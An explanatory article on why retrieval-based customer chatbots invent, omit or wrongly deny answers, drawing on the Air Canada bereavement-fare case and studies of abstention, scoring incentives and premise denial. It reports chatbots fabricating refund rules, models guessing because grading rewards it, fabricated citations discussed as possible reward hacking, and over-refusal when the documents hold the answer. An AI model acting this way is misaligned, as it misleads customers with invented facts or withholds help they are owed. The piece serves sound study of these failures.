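# Fabricated and missing answers in customer chatbots that draw on a company's own documents

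## How a chatbot answers from a company's documents

A customer chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions on a company's website or in its app. Many companies now build theirs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one word-fragment at a time. Researchers call what a model can state from its training alone its parametric knowledge. This knowledge usually includes little about any one company's refund rules, and it stops at the date the training ended. So companies pair the model with a program that searches a collection of company documents (the knowledge base), and the model writes its answer from the passages found. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

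RAG chatbots still invent facts, leave out conditions that matter, and answer questions their documents do not cover. People commonly call the invented facts hallucinations, though researchers define the word in several incompatible ways.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot told customers who had "already travelled" that they could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its reply also linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it may not have been a RAG system. But whether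 a customer can claim the discount after travelling is a useful example for explaining how a current system works, because Air Canada's own pages contain both the answer and a passage that could be mistaken for it.

### Preparing the documents

Before the chatbot takes any questions, software splits each document into passages, also called chunks. OpenAI's developer guide gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, or roughly 600 English words (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each passage repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before it, so a sentence split at a boundary usually appears whole in the neighbouring passage.

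Where a document is cut into passages can matter a good deal. Air Canada's *Bereavement travel* page lists what the policy covers, then what it does not. The last item in the second list is "Requests for bereavement consideration after travel has been completed". A cut just above that line would produce a passage with those words but without the heading that makes them an exclusion. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a similar example from finance, in which a passage about revenue growing 3% over the previous quarter doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Anthropic's remedy is to have a model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage and attach them before indexing.

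Many systems then index every passage twice, the first time by keyword. BM25, a common rule for scoring keyword matches, gives higher scores to passages that share words with the query, especially rare ones. It also limits how much repeated words raise the score and adjusts for passage length. It works well for exact strings, such as an error code that a customer copied from a screen.

The second index works by meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (256 of them in one OpenAI default), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the customer's question in the same way and compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p by the cosine of the angle between them:

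cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

A value near 1 means the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. OpenAI illustrates the difference between keyword and embedding search with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap and 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 40% on keyword overlap and 28% on embedding similarity, so keyword search alone would rank it first.

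### Searching, ranking and writing

Many systems first rewrite the customer's question for the search engine. If the earlier conversation has made clear that the customer means the bereavement discount, "May I claim the discount after I have travelled?" might become "bereavement fare claim after travel". The software may also use document labels to narrow the search. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that labels each document by product, language region and date, so that a search can stay within the right product and the latest version of the content.

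Searching both indexes gives two ranked lists, which the software has to merge, commonly by reciprocal rank fusion. A passage at rank r in a list scores 1/(k + r), where k is a constant, often 60, and the software adds the passage's scores from both lists. A passage ranked tenth on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029. A passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so agreement between the two searches counts for more than a single first place.

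The next step is reranking, in which a second model scores each surviving passage for relevance to the question and only the best go forward. Anthropic cut 150 candidates to 20 in its own tests. This step is hard for the discount question because a neighbouring Air Canada page, *Refund and Exchange Policy in Case of Death*, uses much of the same vocabulary, such as "death", "family", "refund" and "travel". That page covers refunds and ticket changes, including conditions for refunds after travel has begun, but not the bereavement discount. A passage from it could easily rank beside the right one or above it.

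The software then pastes the chosen passages and the question into a single text, the prompt. In OpenAI's sample code, the prompt opens with an instruction to "Produce a concise answer to the query based on the provided sources." The passages follow, each labelled with its file name, and then the customer's question. A version of the sample in another programming language uses the stricter wording "using only the provided sources". Both instructions are requests in plain English. The model generates its answer token by token, drawing on both the prompt and what it learned in training, and no mechanism keeps the two separate.

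### Agentic retrieval

A fixed pipeline searches once, before the model starts to write. In an agentic system, the search engine is a tool the model can use while it works, and the model controls when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes the arrangement as a loop. At each step t, the model picks an action based on its working memory M_t, which at the start holds only the customer's question. The action may be a search, a reasoning step, a call to another tool, or STOP. The result is added to the memory, giving M_{t+1}, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model picks STOP or reaches a fixed maximum number of steps, and the answer is drawn from what the memory then holds. Under the survey's definition, a system is agentic only if the model writes each new query in light of what it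 has already found, which excludes systems that search again after a preset number of words.

On the discount question, a first search for "bereavement fare" might return only the list of eligible relatives and ticket types. An agentic system can detect that something is missing and search again for claims after completed travel, whereas a fixed pipeline searches only once. But the model in an agentic system may also stop after the first search, or skip searching and answer from parametric knowledge. LinkedIn's support system is agentic, and smaller companies can buy a ready-made equivalent such as OpenAI's *File search*, which runs when the model calls it. The answer includes citations to the company's files.

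### Why companies search instead of retraining

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the company's documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAG, argued against relying on this because replacing the documents can update the system's answers without retraining. Its system joined a pretrained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Lewis and colleagues then swapped indexes from 2016 and 2018 and asked who held 82 offices that had changed hands in between. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the index for the right year, and 12% or fewer with the wrong one.

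These systems appeal to support departments mainly because changing the files changes the facts the chatbot draws on. Wang and colleagues avoided fine-tuning at LinkedIn because support knowledge changes too quickly for retraining to keep up, and they cite earlier experiments in which retrieval often worked better than one form of fine-tuning for teaching models new facts. When LinkedIn refreshes its content, the system directs all searches to the newest snapshot, so they no longer reach superseded pages, even though those pages haven't been deleted. Such updates are quick but not always instant. OpenAI warns that a search may briefly return text from a file after it has been removed.

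Retrieval also makes answers easier to trace. Each passage comes with its file name or web address, so the chatbot can link to its source, and an employee investigating a complaint can see which passages the model was given. A fine-tuned model has no such record, because the facts are stored in its numerical weights. For a company with few documents, there is a simpler option. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that a knowledge base of under 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages, could be included whole in the prompt, with no search step.

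### Faithful to the documents, and true

A link to a source shows where an answer came from, but not whether the source is right, so the literature separates two standards. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls them faithfulness, meaning adherence to the input, and factuality, meaning correctness. An answer can meet either standard without meeting the other.

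An answer can be faithful to a company's documents and still be false. CTV News' *What do Canadian airlines offer in terms of bereavement fares*, an older report, describes an Air Canada policy of giving refunds after travel on international flights to customers who applied within 90 days of the death. If a page with that rule had stayed in the knowledge base, a chatbot could retrieve it, tell a customer that refunds were available after travel, and cite the page, although the policy no longer exists. No public evidence connects the old rule to the 90 days in Moffatt's chat, which the chatbot counted from the ticket's issue date rather than from the death.

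A true answer can also be an unsupported claim, meaning that nothing in the retrieved passages backs it. Suppose the search returns only the passage on eligible ticket types, but the model correctly answers that customers cannot claim after travelling, because it learned the rule in training or guessed. The company cannot tell this answer from a wrong guess by checking it against the retrieved passages.

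What counts as an error depends on the standard a researcher picks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model given a text that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but one who studies general question answering would not.

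Liu and colleagues propose that every study should name the reference it uses to judge truth and state which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown against that reference, and an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. LinkedIn's rule is stricter. Wang and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that they cannot attribute to the retrieved articles. A chatbot that adds a correct phone number missing from those articles has therefore hallucinated under LinkedIn's rule but not under Liu and colleagues' rule. Hallucination rates based on the two rules would measure different things.

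### What the customer may receive

For the discount question, the possible replies fall into six kinds.

| Outcome | Sample reply | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | "No. You have to request the bereavement fare before your travel is complete." | It matches the current policy and settles the question. |
| Correct with an omission | "We offer reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family." | Every word is true, but the exclusion of completed trips is missing. |
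| Unsupported claim | "Yes. Send us your ticket within 90 days and we will refund the difference." | No retrieved passage backs it. |
| Premise denial | "Air Canada does not have a bereavement discount." | The search found nothing on the discount, and the reply treats that as proof that none exists. |
| Abstention | "I can't find a rule on claims made after travel." | The documents really do lack the rule. |
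| Over-refusal | "I can't find a rule on claims made after travel." | The documents contain the rule. |

The last two replies are identical, so only someone who knows what is in the knowledge base can tell proper caution from a failure to help. Checking for unsupported claims also misses omissions, because a reply can leave out the one condition that mattered and still contain no unsupported claim. LinkedIn therefore scores completeness separately, by whether the response addresses every part of the customer's question.

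Premise denial, the least familiar item in the table, is easy to mistake for a careful answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, using pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. One question concerned copper horse armor, which the wiki did not document until that July. Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that its passages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B denied the premise, answering that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points of protection, when the correct figure is 4. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8, which was an unsupported claim.

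The passages given to Qwen3 did lack the item. But documents are not always up to date, so an item's absence from them cannot show that it does not exist. For example, a company may have launched a new fare yesterday and not yet indexed the page. Thakur and colleagues judge a denial by whether the system had grounds for it, so even a denial that happens to be right counts as a failure to recognise missing knowledge. For the customer, a denial is arguably worse than an abstention, which at least leaves a reason to ask someone else.

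### Unsupervised use

A chatbot works unsupervised when its answers go to customers without a person approving each one, even if the company monitors their quality. LinkedIn, for example, scores its system's responses automatically, compares the scores with periodic human labels, and usually revises the system weekly. These checks can improve later answers, but they don't involve an employee approving each answer before the customer sees it.

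A chatbot that answers customers directly differs from a tool that drafts replies for staff. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one such drafting tool using data from 5,172 customer-support workers. It suggested replies during live chats, which the workers could edit or ignore, and the workers remained responsible for the conversation. If such a tool invents a 90-day refund, an employee who may know the rule sees the draft first, though how reliably employees catch such errors is a separate question. An unsupervised chatbot sends the same error straight to the customer, who asked because they did not know the rule. Access to the drafting tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, but that figure measures workers and software together, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

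## Why retrieval does not stop fabrication

Retrieval puts the company's text in front of the model, but the model still replies when the search returns the wrong passages. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) catalogued the failures of three RAG systems they had built: a research assistant for doctoral students, a tutor for a university course, and a test system that answered 1,000 biomedical questions. Two of the seven failure points concern the answer's format and level of detail. In the other five, the information the customer needs does not get from the documents into the reply.

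### Where the answer gets lost

Whether a failure is a fabrication or an omission depends mostly on what the prompt contains when the model starts to write, although Barnett and colleagues don't sort the failures they describe this way.

| Failure | Step at which the answer is lost | How a fabrication arises | How an omission arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content absent | Knowledge base | The model fills the gap as it writes | The model answers the part that the documents cover and skips the rest |
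| Passage not retrieved | Search and ranking | The model fills the gap as it writes | The general rule reaches the prompt without its exception |
| Passage dropped | Assembly of the prompt | The model fills the gap as it writes | The general rule reaches the prompt without its exception |
| Answer not extracted | Writing | The model misreads the right passage or relies on a wrong one | The model overlooks a condition among irrelevant text |
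| Answer incomplete | Writing | Does not apply | The model leaves out something that the prompt contained |

A single search failure can cause a chatbot to invent an answer or leave out a fact. Suppose the passage that excludes completed trips from Air Canada's bereavement discount ranks 21st, and the software keeps only the top 20. If a customer asks about claiming the discount after travel, the chatbot may invent a deadline because the prompt has nothing on the subject. A customer who asks how the discount works may get a summary that accurately covers the 20 passages but omits the exclusion.

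The model is left with related text that doesn't contain the answer whether the answer was never in the documents, the search missed the passage containing it, or that passage was found but then dropped. This happens because a search set to return the top 20 passages returns 20 even when none of them is useful. Barnett and colleagues warn that a chatbot can respond to a question close to the documents' subject even when the documents don't answer it.

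When a fixed pipeline retrieves text that lacks the answer, the model can avoid fabricating one only by abstaining. As Mishra and colleagues point out, it cannot pause partway through a reply to request missing text, so a poor search carries over into the answer. An agentic system can search again, which helps if the needed passage exists. If it doesn't, more searching brings in more passages that are related but don't answer the question, and a wrong conclusion from an early step can shape later queries.

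### Why "use only the provided sources" is not a barrier

Companies commonly try to prevent fabrication by instructing the chatbot to answer only from the retrieved passages. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training RAG models to abstain, sorts questions in a way that helps explain why this can fail. Like the earlier *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), it sorts them by whether the model already knows the answer and whether the search supplies it. The model counts as knowing an answer if it gets the question right often enough when asked several times without documents. Another model, GPT-4o, judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer.

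| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Reply that Shin and colleagues want | Reply under "use only the provided sources" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer from memory | Abstain |
| No | Yes | Answer from the passages | Answer from the passages |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

The two policies differ when the model could answer correctly from memory but the search fails. Shin and colleagues worked mainly with general-knowledge questions, where a right answer from memory is useful. A company has reason to prefer abstention, because it can't check a rule the model recalled from memory against the retrieved passages. When neither the model's memory nor the search provides the answer, Shin and colleagues train the model against every reply except abstention, even a correct one, so that it doesn't learn to guess.

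To follow the company's instruction, the model has to determine whether the passages contain the answer, and it can get this wrong. It may treat a passage about refunds after a death as if it covered the bereavement discount, which makes the reply look supported. If no passage is relevant, it may produce a familiar-sounding airline rule from its training.

The instruction cannot rule out either mistake. Shin and colleagues write the model's task as P(y | q, C), the probability of each possible reply y given the question q and the retrieved passages C. An instruction only adds to the text that this probability depends on. It can make abstention much more likely, but unsupported replies remain possible. A developer also cannot switch off the model's parametric knowledge, because the model needs it to interpret the question and the passages. Without it, the model could not connect a customer's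 "I've already flown" with a rule about completed travel.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Training models to abstain reduces the problem but does not remove it. After Shin and colleagues' training, two small models still declined only 41% and 76% of the questions that neither source could answer.

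### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace this readiness to answer back to how developers train and grade models. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They start from the observation that a model which can generate statements can also sort them: take a statement, check whether the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and label it valid or invalid accordingly. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors. In the simplest case,

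error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates.

Telling correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be predicted from a name. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. A refund deadline is also an arbitrary fact, and a small company's may appear on only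 one web page, so the model's memory is likely to be a poor substitute when the search misses that page.

Training after pretraining could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for correct answers, so a wrong answer scored the same as an abstention. Under such grading, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". With retrieval, guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search leaves the answer uncertain.

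*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows how counting only right answers can affect a developer's choices. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of the total to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would have ranked the more reliable version lower.

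Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is better than the 0 for abstaining only when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses c = 4 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8. A model that is 75% sure should then abstain, since answering would lose a quarter of a point on average. With c = 0 the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. The idea of trading errors against abstentions goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Kalai and colleagues also propose that a test state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

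In customer service, an abstention is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth b, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(1 + c). With c = 4, a smooth transfer to an employee worth 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.9, while an abstention that leaves the customer with nowhere to turn, worth −0.5, lowers it to 0.7. A company that judges its chatbot by containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach an employee, lowers the threshold further and may also reward wrong answers.

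### Assumptions and objections

The argument assumes that benchmark scores shape how models behave, and the evidence for this is indirect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used 900 questions about court cases and about scientific and medical literature to compare open models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, as the incentive account would suggest. But Naboulsi had also predicted beforehand that the rise would be steepest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Models that simply follow a request for citations could produce the same results. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

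*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites another result consistent with the view that training rewards guessing. On a benchmark of 20 datasets, training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, and reasoning training changes more than the incentive to guess.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. They argue that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) continues patterns in text and has no internal record of what it knows. In their view, it must always continue the text, and no reward can teach it when to stop. They conclude that only an external checker can prevent fabrication, and their main evidence is a checker they developed.

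A model that always continues the text can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, similarly says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. At least one model also has an internal confidence signal that affects whether it answers, which counts against the more serious objection that models lack any usable sense of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Google's Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Strengthening this pattern while the model worked made it abstain less often, and weakening it made it abstain more often.

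That doesn't make the signal accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive without ensuring that it can estimate its chance of being right accurately. Kumaran and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions without retrieved documents, so their result can't show whether a model's confidence would fall when a passage looks relevant but lacks the answer, the case that matters most for a company chatbot.

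Even a model that estimates its chances of being right well must also abstain when they fall below the threshold, and so far models have done this badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and found that the models barely changed how often they abstained. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models did somewhat better in the *Nature* study, where four leading models of late 2025 abstained more as the penalty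 rose. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Stating in the prompt how serious an error would be can change how often a chatbot declines to answer without making it decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A company therefore shouldn't expect to control its chatbot's caution precisely this way.

The argument also treats each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. But a reply to a customer often contains several claims. A model that applied the threshold to each claim separately would drop the doubtful ones, turning some fabrications into omissions that the customer would still need to know about.

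### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how the causes combine. Suppose customers ask 100 questions. The documents have no answer to 10 of them, and the search misses the right passage for 9 of the other 90, so the model's prompt lacks the answer to 19 questions. The model declines half of these and answers the rest wrongly, which gives 9.5 wrong replies. It also misreads the passages for 3% of the remaining 81 questions, which adds about 2.4. About 12 replies are therefore wrong, even though the search works for 90% of the answerable questions and the model reads correctly 97% of the time.

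The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Figure changed | Starting value | Wrong replies if it is halved | Wrong replies if it falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no answer in the documents | 10 of 100 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Search misses | 10% of answerable questions | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Questions answered without the passage | 50% of 19 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
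| Misread passages | 3% of 81 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

How often the model answers without the passage matters most here. Even perfect search would leave almost 8 wrong replies, 5 of them on questions that the documents never covered. But this ranking depends on the starting values. Misreading can occur on 81 questions, while answering without the passage can occur on only 19, so an extra percentage point of misreading adds 0.8 wrong replies, compared with 0.2 for answering without the passage. If the model misread about 12% of the passages it was given, the two would cause equally many errors.

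The example treats every guess as wrong, but some will be right. If one in five were, the total would fall to about 10. The example also counts a reply as right when it gives the general rule but omits the exception, which leaves some errors out of the total.

Extra caution can also make the chatbot refuse questions it could have answered, which the table does not show. Suppose a stricter prompt makes the model decline 90% of the 19 questions it cannot answer, instead of half, but also 10% of the 81 it can. Wrong replies fall from about 12 to 4, and right ones from about 79 to 71. The chatbot is now worse if only right answers count, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 4, its score rises from 31 to 54. The two versions score the same when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is about 1 point, so the choice between them depends on how much a wrong answer harms the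 company and its customers.

### Stale and contradictory documents

The example so far assumes that any answer in a passage is correct. If 5% of the 81 passages are out of date and the model repeats them faithfully, it gives about 4 more wrong replies, for a total of 16. A model that declined all 19 of the other questions would still give about 6 wrong replies, 4 of them from outdated passages.

A confidence threshold offers little protection against answers based on outdated passages. An answer's accuracy depends on whether the model has read the passage correctly and whether the passage is still true. The prompt contains good evidence about the first but may contain none about how old the rule is, especially if the date was in a heading that ended up in another passage. A model could therefore have good reason, based on the prompt, to be very confident and still repeat a rule that the company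 has abolished.

A company's documents can also contradict each other. If the search returns both the old rule and the new one, the correct answer is in the prompt, but the model has to choose between them, and either choice would be faithful to one of the passages. Barnett and colleagues name contradictory information as a typical reason why a model fails to extract an answer that it has been given.

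The model's own knowledge is an unreliable tiebreaker. Shin and colleagues' method calculates a conflict score designed to rise when the model's memory and the retrieved passages disagree, and to fall when either source is uncertain. The model may have no firm memory of a rule specific to one company, so an outdated passage about that rule would raise little conflict. When the two sources do conflict, the training typically teaches the model to favor strong retrieved evidence. This is the right policy when the page is newer than the model's memory, but not when the page is outdated.

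The more reliable remedy is to maintain the documents by removing outdated pages and dating the passages that remain. LinkedIn sends every search to the newest snapshot of its content, which keeps out old versions of a page but would not catch a page that nobody updated when the policy changed.

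## Experiments in which the documents lack the answer

To measure how often a chatbot invents an answer that its documents lack, researchers have to establish that the answer is missing. They can rarely do this with real conversations, because the search may have missed a passage that covers the question, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Experimenters therefore control what the documents contain, and some also check what the models could have learned.

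### How DeclineCraft creates missing knowledge

In DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test that includes the copper horse armor question, models can search 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, split into 11,612 passages. Thakur and colleagues took 700 answerable questions from these pages. They took another 300 questions from 170 pages that the wiki's contributors created after that date, which the models cannot search.

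A language model wrote both sets of questions the same way. It started with a short scenario based on the older pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, and added a question about one fact from a related page. A second model checked that the older pages answered the first set and not the second, and the researchers reviewed the whole second set by hand. They also tested whether the phrasing revealed which questions were unanswerable. A simple classifier, given the questions without the names of game items, scored 0.57 at telling the sets apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

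The models might still have read the newer pages in training, so the researchers asked them the 300 questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest, at 19.8%. Its published knowledge cut-off is June 2024, before any of the newer pages existed, so its right answers were most likely guesses from older rules of the game. The results therefore gave no sign that any of the models had learned the new pages.

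The study covers 27 models in 40 configurations, because 13 of them can run with or without thinking (writing out their reasoning before they reply). Under the prompt, a model may use both the passages and its own knowledge, but must decline when neither contains the answer. Another model sorts the replies to unanswerable questions into the three kinds seen in the copper horse armor example: abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers. Only abstentions count as correct. On 70 replies that three people also labelled, the sorting model agreed with the majority label 96% of the time.

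### What searching does to abstention

The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. In the last column, the model could trigger up to two more rounds of searching if it rated the first five passages insufficient.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
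| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations, possibly because the retrieved passages can show that the item in question is missing. For the question about copper horse armor, the passages list the older kinds of horse armor, and copper isn't among them. Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8 armor points when answering from memory, but abstained once it had these passages. The average model still failed to abstain on more than two in five unanswerable questions.

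Letting the models search again made them worse at abstaining when the documents lacked the answer. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions improved by less than one percentage point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off date. It abstained after one search, but after further searches it found a page on the older Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature and answered with the Magma Cube's three sizes.

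Part of the fall in correct abstention probably comes from the extra text. When Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages from a single search instead of five, correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. With repeated searches, it fell further, to 44.9%. The rest of the fall may come from the follow-up queries, or from the intermediate prompt, because models are told to judge only whether the passages are sufficient and the prompt doesn't mention the option of declining. The experiment can't separate these causes.

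It also left little room for repeated searching to improve accuracy, because the first search already returned the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. A company whose first search fails more often could gain more accuracy from an agentic system, but it would still have reason to check how the system handles questions that the company's documents don't cover.

More elaborate retrieval had a similar but weaker effect. Across 12 models, adding both query rewriting and reranking to the standard search lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models, but only 3 of 60 single-model comparisons between the standard search and its alternatives were statistically significant. Plain keyword search had the highest abstention rate, 59.4%, but lowered accuracy by about four points.

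Removing the scenarios and asking only the questions also raised correct abstention for all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. The scenarios lead the system to retrieve passages about familiar parts of the game, which look relevant but don't help. The same may happen when customers explain their situation before asking a question.

### Model size, release date and thinking

Using a larger or newer model may not solve the problem. Among DeclineCraft's 20 open-weight models, the larger ones were more accurate on answerable questions, but they didn't abstain significantly more often on unanswerable ones. Release date made no significant difference either across all 27 models.

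Models differed widely. With one search and with thinking switched off, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B correctly abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions, and its family of models often denied that the item in the question existed.

When the models had no documents, turning on thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. Of the 13 models with optional thinking, 8 showed significant decreases and none showed a significant increase. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, with 372 replies changing from abstention to denial and only 51 changing the other way. With one search, the average barely changed because the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average while the other seven lost 11.6.

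These last results depend on counting a denial as a failure. If denials counted as abstentions, thinking would no longer lower the rate when there is no retrieval, and newer models would look better than older ones. The effect of searching would remain, with rates of 49.5% without retrieval, 70.2% with one search and 63.9% with repeated searches.

A model that reasons at length may recognise that a question can't be answered and answer it anyway, at least in mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models problems that lacked necessary information, and interrupted their reasoning to ask for an answer or an explanation. When interrupted, models that went on to invent a solution could often explain why the problem had none. By the end of the reasoning, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also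 tell answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy. A missing refund rule may be harder for a chatbot to notice, because the gap is in its search results, whereas a flaw in a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself.

DeclineCraft uses a single, well-maintained wiki about a game, and company documents may be messier. The 27 models include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash but no Claude model and none of the largest models from OpenAI or Google, so the lack of a link with size or date may not hold for frontier models. Thakur and colleagues also didn't test a prompt warning the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. A company could easily add such a warning, and it might reduce premise denials.

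### Two studies in which searching lowered abstention

In an earlier experiment, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. This seems to contradict the finding that one search helps, but all of these questions had answers, so some of the drop came from models using the retrieved text to correctly answer questions they had declined without it.

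Joren and colleagues define retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. This judgement doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can make it while a chatbot is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the judge, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

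When the text was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they were right 35–62% of the time. Some of these questions required only a yes or no, which a guess gets right half the time, and others let a model combine part of an answer in the text with something it had learned in training. A strict rule against answering from insufficient text would therefore have blocked many correct answers. It would probably block fewer in a company chatbot, because a model is less likely to have learned one company's rules in training than the general knowledge in these tests.

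Researchers at Apple and Duke University assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). The other questions concerned things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary details ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Nine models answered with and without a search tool, which they could use up to ten times. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%.

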